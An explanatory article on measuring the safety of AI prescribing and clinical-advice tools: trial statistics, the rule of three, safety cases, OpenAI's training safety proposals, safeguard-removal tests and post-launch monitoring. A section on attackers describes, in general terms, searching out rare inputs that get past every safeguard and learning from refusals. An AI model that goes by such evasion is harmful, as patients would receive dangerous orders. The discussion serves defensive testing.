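The tool reduces failures at both clinics but appears to increase them overall, because three-quarters of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

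The trial's adjustment accounted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, which probably explain the reversal. One busy officer with many failures can noticeably change the raw total, even if the tool had nothing to do with those failures. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

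The adjusted result still doesn't establish a benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

### What could the Penda trial have detected?

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A common formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

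patients per group = 7.84 × D × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. D allows for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and the trial assumed that it was 1.5.

The formula gives a total of about 7,000 patients across both groups for a fall from 2% to 1%. The researchers planned for 9,000, partly to allow for patients they couldn't reach afterwards. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, smaller effects need far more patients. A fall from 2% to 1.6% would take about 52,000.

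The real effect could easily be smaller than that. Suppose clinicians' errors cause half of all treatment failures, and AI Consult prevents 13% of those errors. Failures would then fall by 6.5%, from 2% to 1.87%, and a trial would need about half a million patients to detect the change. So the two Penda studies are compatible. Clinicians may well have made fewer errors, and a few patients may have benefited, but the trial was too small to detect a benefit of that size.

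Effects on rare injuries are even harder to detect. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with either a large reduction in the odds or a near doubling. The researchers cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

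Agweyu and colleagues warn in the paper's discussion that observing no difference isn't evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe, although the abstract calls the assistance "safe". An independent review did find that the tool caused none of the serious events, which is reassuring about the cases that occurred.

Clinicians in the trial also often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice justified only 28.4% of the time. A better model would have had limited effect if clinicians treated its advice the same way.

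### How many clean cases are enough?

A clinic will often have no failures to analyse. It might run 250 renewals, find no failures, and want to know how high the true failure rate could still be.

If the app fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent requests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

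Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, since the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n clean renewals, meaning renewals without a failure. After 250 clean renewals, it could still be 1.2%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the clinic would need about 30,000 clean renewals, which would take 600 days at 50 a day. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the clinic would then need about 47,000 renewals to support the same claim.

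The rule holds only if someone notices every failure. If reviewers catch only 60% of wrong orders, the limit for 250 apparently clean renewals rises from 1.2% to 2%. The cases must also be independent. Ten renewals for each of 25 patients provide much less information than one for each of 250, because a fault in one patient's record may affect all ten.

The tested requests also need to resemble later ones. Thirty thousand renewals from young adults would reveal little about patients in their eighties with failing kidneys. A new model version also breaks the assumption that past results predict later ones, so the clinic can't simply add the new version's clean cases to the old version's.

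### Attackers don't choose cases at random

The rule of three does not apply when someone is looking for the cases that fail. Suppose one unusual wording gets past every safeguard and occurs in only one of 10 million ordinary messages. A test on 30,000 ordinary messages would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time and share it with others.

A system with no failures in 30,000 test cases could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker making 30,000 random attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Software can easily make that many attempts unless the clinic limits them, and real attackers also learn from each refusal.

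Testers can instead measure how much effort a successful attack takes. If experienced testers spend 300 hours on the prescription app without obtaining a drug that isn't on its list, a patient who tries for an evening will probably fail too, but a criminal group with more time and better tools might succeed. Testers can't convert 300 hours of failed attacks into a probability as they can with 300 clean renewals, because the next tester may have an idea that none of the others had. Someone could also publish a new technique that works in minutes, which is another reason to keep repeating the tests.

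### How does a safety case combine the evidence?

No single study covers rare accidents, deliberate attacks and careless reviewers. Engineers in other industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an app that is safe for renewing contraceptives may not be safe for renewing methotrexate.

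A safety case needs both test results and an explanation of why they support the claim that a system is safe. The explanation lets a critic find the weakest step in the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on those models, so the supplier of a clinic's app would need its own safety case.

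In this invented example, the clinic's main claim is that fewer than 3 in every 10,000 requests from adults renewing a listed drug will result in a dangerous order reaching the pharmacy. The clinic divides this claim into three parts and makes a separate claim about attacks.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | When to restrict or withdraw the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model drafts a dangerous order for at most 1% of requests | Pharmacists check 5,000 drafts that the app doesn't send | Future patients will resemble these | The rate passes 1.5% in any month |
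| The automatic checks together miss at most 5% of dangerous drafts | 1,000 dangerous drafts run through the assembled app | The test drafts resemble real ones | Anyone changes a model or rule without a retest |
| Clinicians approve at most 40% of the dangerous orders that reach them | 200 planted orders that had passed every automatic check | Clinicians are as careful on an ordinary day | They approve more than half of the planted orders in any quarter |
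| Outsiders can't obtain unlisted drugs | 300 hours of attacks by skilled testers | Likely attackers have less skill or time | Anyone finds an attack that works |

Multiplying the first three figures gives 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0002, or 2 dangerous orders in 10,000 requests. That is within the limit, but if each of the three rates were really a fifth higher, the result would be about 3.5 in 10,000 and the claim would be false.

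The multiplication is valid only because the clinic measured clinicians on orders that the automatic checks had already missed. These orders are likely to be subtle, since safeguards often miss the same cases. If the clinic had planted obvious errors instead, clinicians might have caught most of them, and the estimate would have been too low. If clinicians approve 80% of the subtle orders, the true figure is 4 in 10,000.

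Dividing the claim into parts makes it practical to test, because the clinic can concentrate on dangerous cases, which are rare in ordinary use. Showing directly that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 would take 10,000 requests without a failure. If the true rate is 2 in 10,000, that would happen only about one time in seven, so a clinic with an acceptable app would usually fail to prove it.

### OpenAI's proposal

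In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a similar discipline for the company's own work. It would require structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

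According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models. A hospital therefore can't use them as evidence that a medical assistant built on an OpenAI model is safe. But the automatic pause would work well in a clinic. For example, if a pharmacist hasn't looked at a serious alert within 30 minutes, the app could stop sending orders until someone does.

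Individual vetoes are also a good idea, since an objector doesn't have to win a vote. But the managers in OpenAI's scheme all work for the company that wants the training to continue. A clinic could improve on this by giving a veto to a pharmacist from another hospital and paying someone to argue that the safety case is wrong.

OpenAI has since begun to use safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company assesses whether its combined protections are sufficient at each stage, from isolated research through internal use to public release. Utah's phased agreement with Doctronic follows a similar principle.

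A careful case can still omit a hazard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests hadn't covered, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The table above also omits a hazard, because it doesn't cover an order that goes to the wrong patient.

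### Removing one safeguard at a time

A safety case for the whole app doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes. Testers can measure this by running the same test cases through the complete app and through versions that each lack one safeguard, then counting the extra dangerous orders that get through without it.

Suppose the app uses a rule-based check, two model judges and a clinician. Testers prepare 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 safe ones, using invented patients and a simulated pharmacy. The results are hypothetical.

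| Version of the app | Dangerous orders sent | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 70 |
| Without the rules | 45 | 60 |
| Without judge A | 12 | 52 |
| Without judge B | 12 | 55 |
| Without either judge | 31 | 30 |
| Without the clinician | 26 | 58 |

The rules stop 35 dangerous orders that nothing else catches. Each judge stops only two such orders, because the other judge catches nearly the same cases. Removing both judges would raise the number of dangerous orders sent from 10 to 31. The clinic could reasonably remove one judge, which would let through two more dangerous orders in 1,000 and unblock 15 or 18 safe requests, depending on which one it removed.

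Testers should remove safeguards in pairs as well as singly. With four safeguards, that means testing 11 of the 16 possible combinations: the complete app, four versions with one safeguard removed and six with two removed. Automatic checks can usually handle that many. The main constraint is clinicians' time, and no clinician should review the same case in more than one version, because they may remember it. Testers can instead assign cases at random so that different clinicians review different versions.

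The testers should also run the complete app twice. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so two identical versions might send 10 and 13 dangerous orders. If removing a judge then changed the count by two, that would be weak evidence that the judge had any effect.

For deliberate attacks, testers have to attack each version of the app afresh, with the same amount of time for each. If they only replayed attacks that failed against the complete app, they would miss those that work only when a safeguard is removed. An input check that doesn't help with honest mistakes may be essential against deliberate attacks.

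The clinic shouldn't remove a safeguard from real patients' care to test its effect. It can get some of the same information from what Penda calls shadow mode, in which AI Consult ran for the comparison group and recorded its alerts without showing them. The clinic could run a new judge this way and count the dangerous orders that clinicians approved but the judge would have flagged. If a pharmacist checks the flagged orders before they go out, patients don't have to bear the risk.

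Shadow mode can't show how clinicians would respond to a visible warning. To measure that, the clinic could randomly choose which clinicians see the new judge's warnings, while everyone keeps the existing safeguards. It should randomise within each site so that each has clinicians in both groups. The outcome should be the number of dangerous orders clinicians approve, because a single clinic would have too few injuries to compare.

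### What should a clinic watch after launch?

Penda's most useful measure was how often a visit ended with a red alert still unresolved, which its managers called the "left in red" rate. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts did only slightly better than those who couldn't. The alerts were generally good, so the managers concluded that clinicians weren't acting on them. The rate fell substantially after the managers started coaching clinicians, chose a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers.

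Even a tool that passed its tests would have achieved little without this monitoring. But a clinician can also lower the rate by following every alert's advice, and the trial's experts judged about 4% of red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe. A clinic that rewards low rates should check that its clinicians still reject bad advice.

For the prescription app, these measures would cover the main ways in which the safety case could fail:

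| Measure | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Dangerous drafts per 1,000 requests | The model, the records or the patients have changed |
| Share of planted errors that clinicians catch | Clinicians are tired, rushed or too trusting |
| Share of requests escalated | A safeguard has become stricter or stopped working |
| Safe requests blocked, by language and age | Some patients are losing access to their medicine |
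| Model version that answered each request | The tested version may no longer be in use |
| Injuries and near misses per 10,000 renewals | The framework is failing, or staff are reporting more |

A monthly count will vary by chance, so the clinic needs to decide in advance how large a rise should trigger an investigation. Suppose reviewers normally find four dangerous orders a month. If nothing has changed, they will find ten or more in about 0.8% of months, so a threshold of ten would cause a false alarm roughly once in ten years. But if the true rate doubled to eight a month, the count would reach ten in only about 28% of months, and the clinic would take three or four months on average to detect the change. A threshold of eight would usually detect the doubling within two months, but it would cause a false alarm about every 20 months. The lower threshold is the better choice because an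 investigation takes a few hours and a dangerous order could kill someone.
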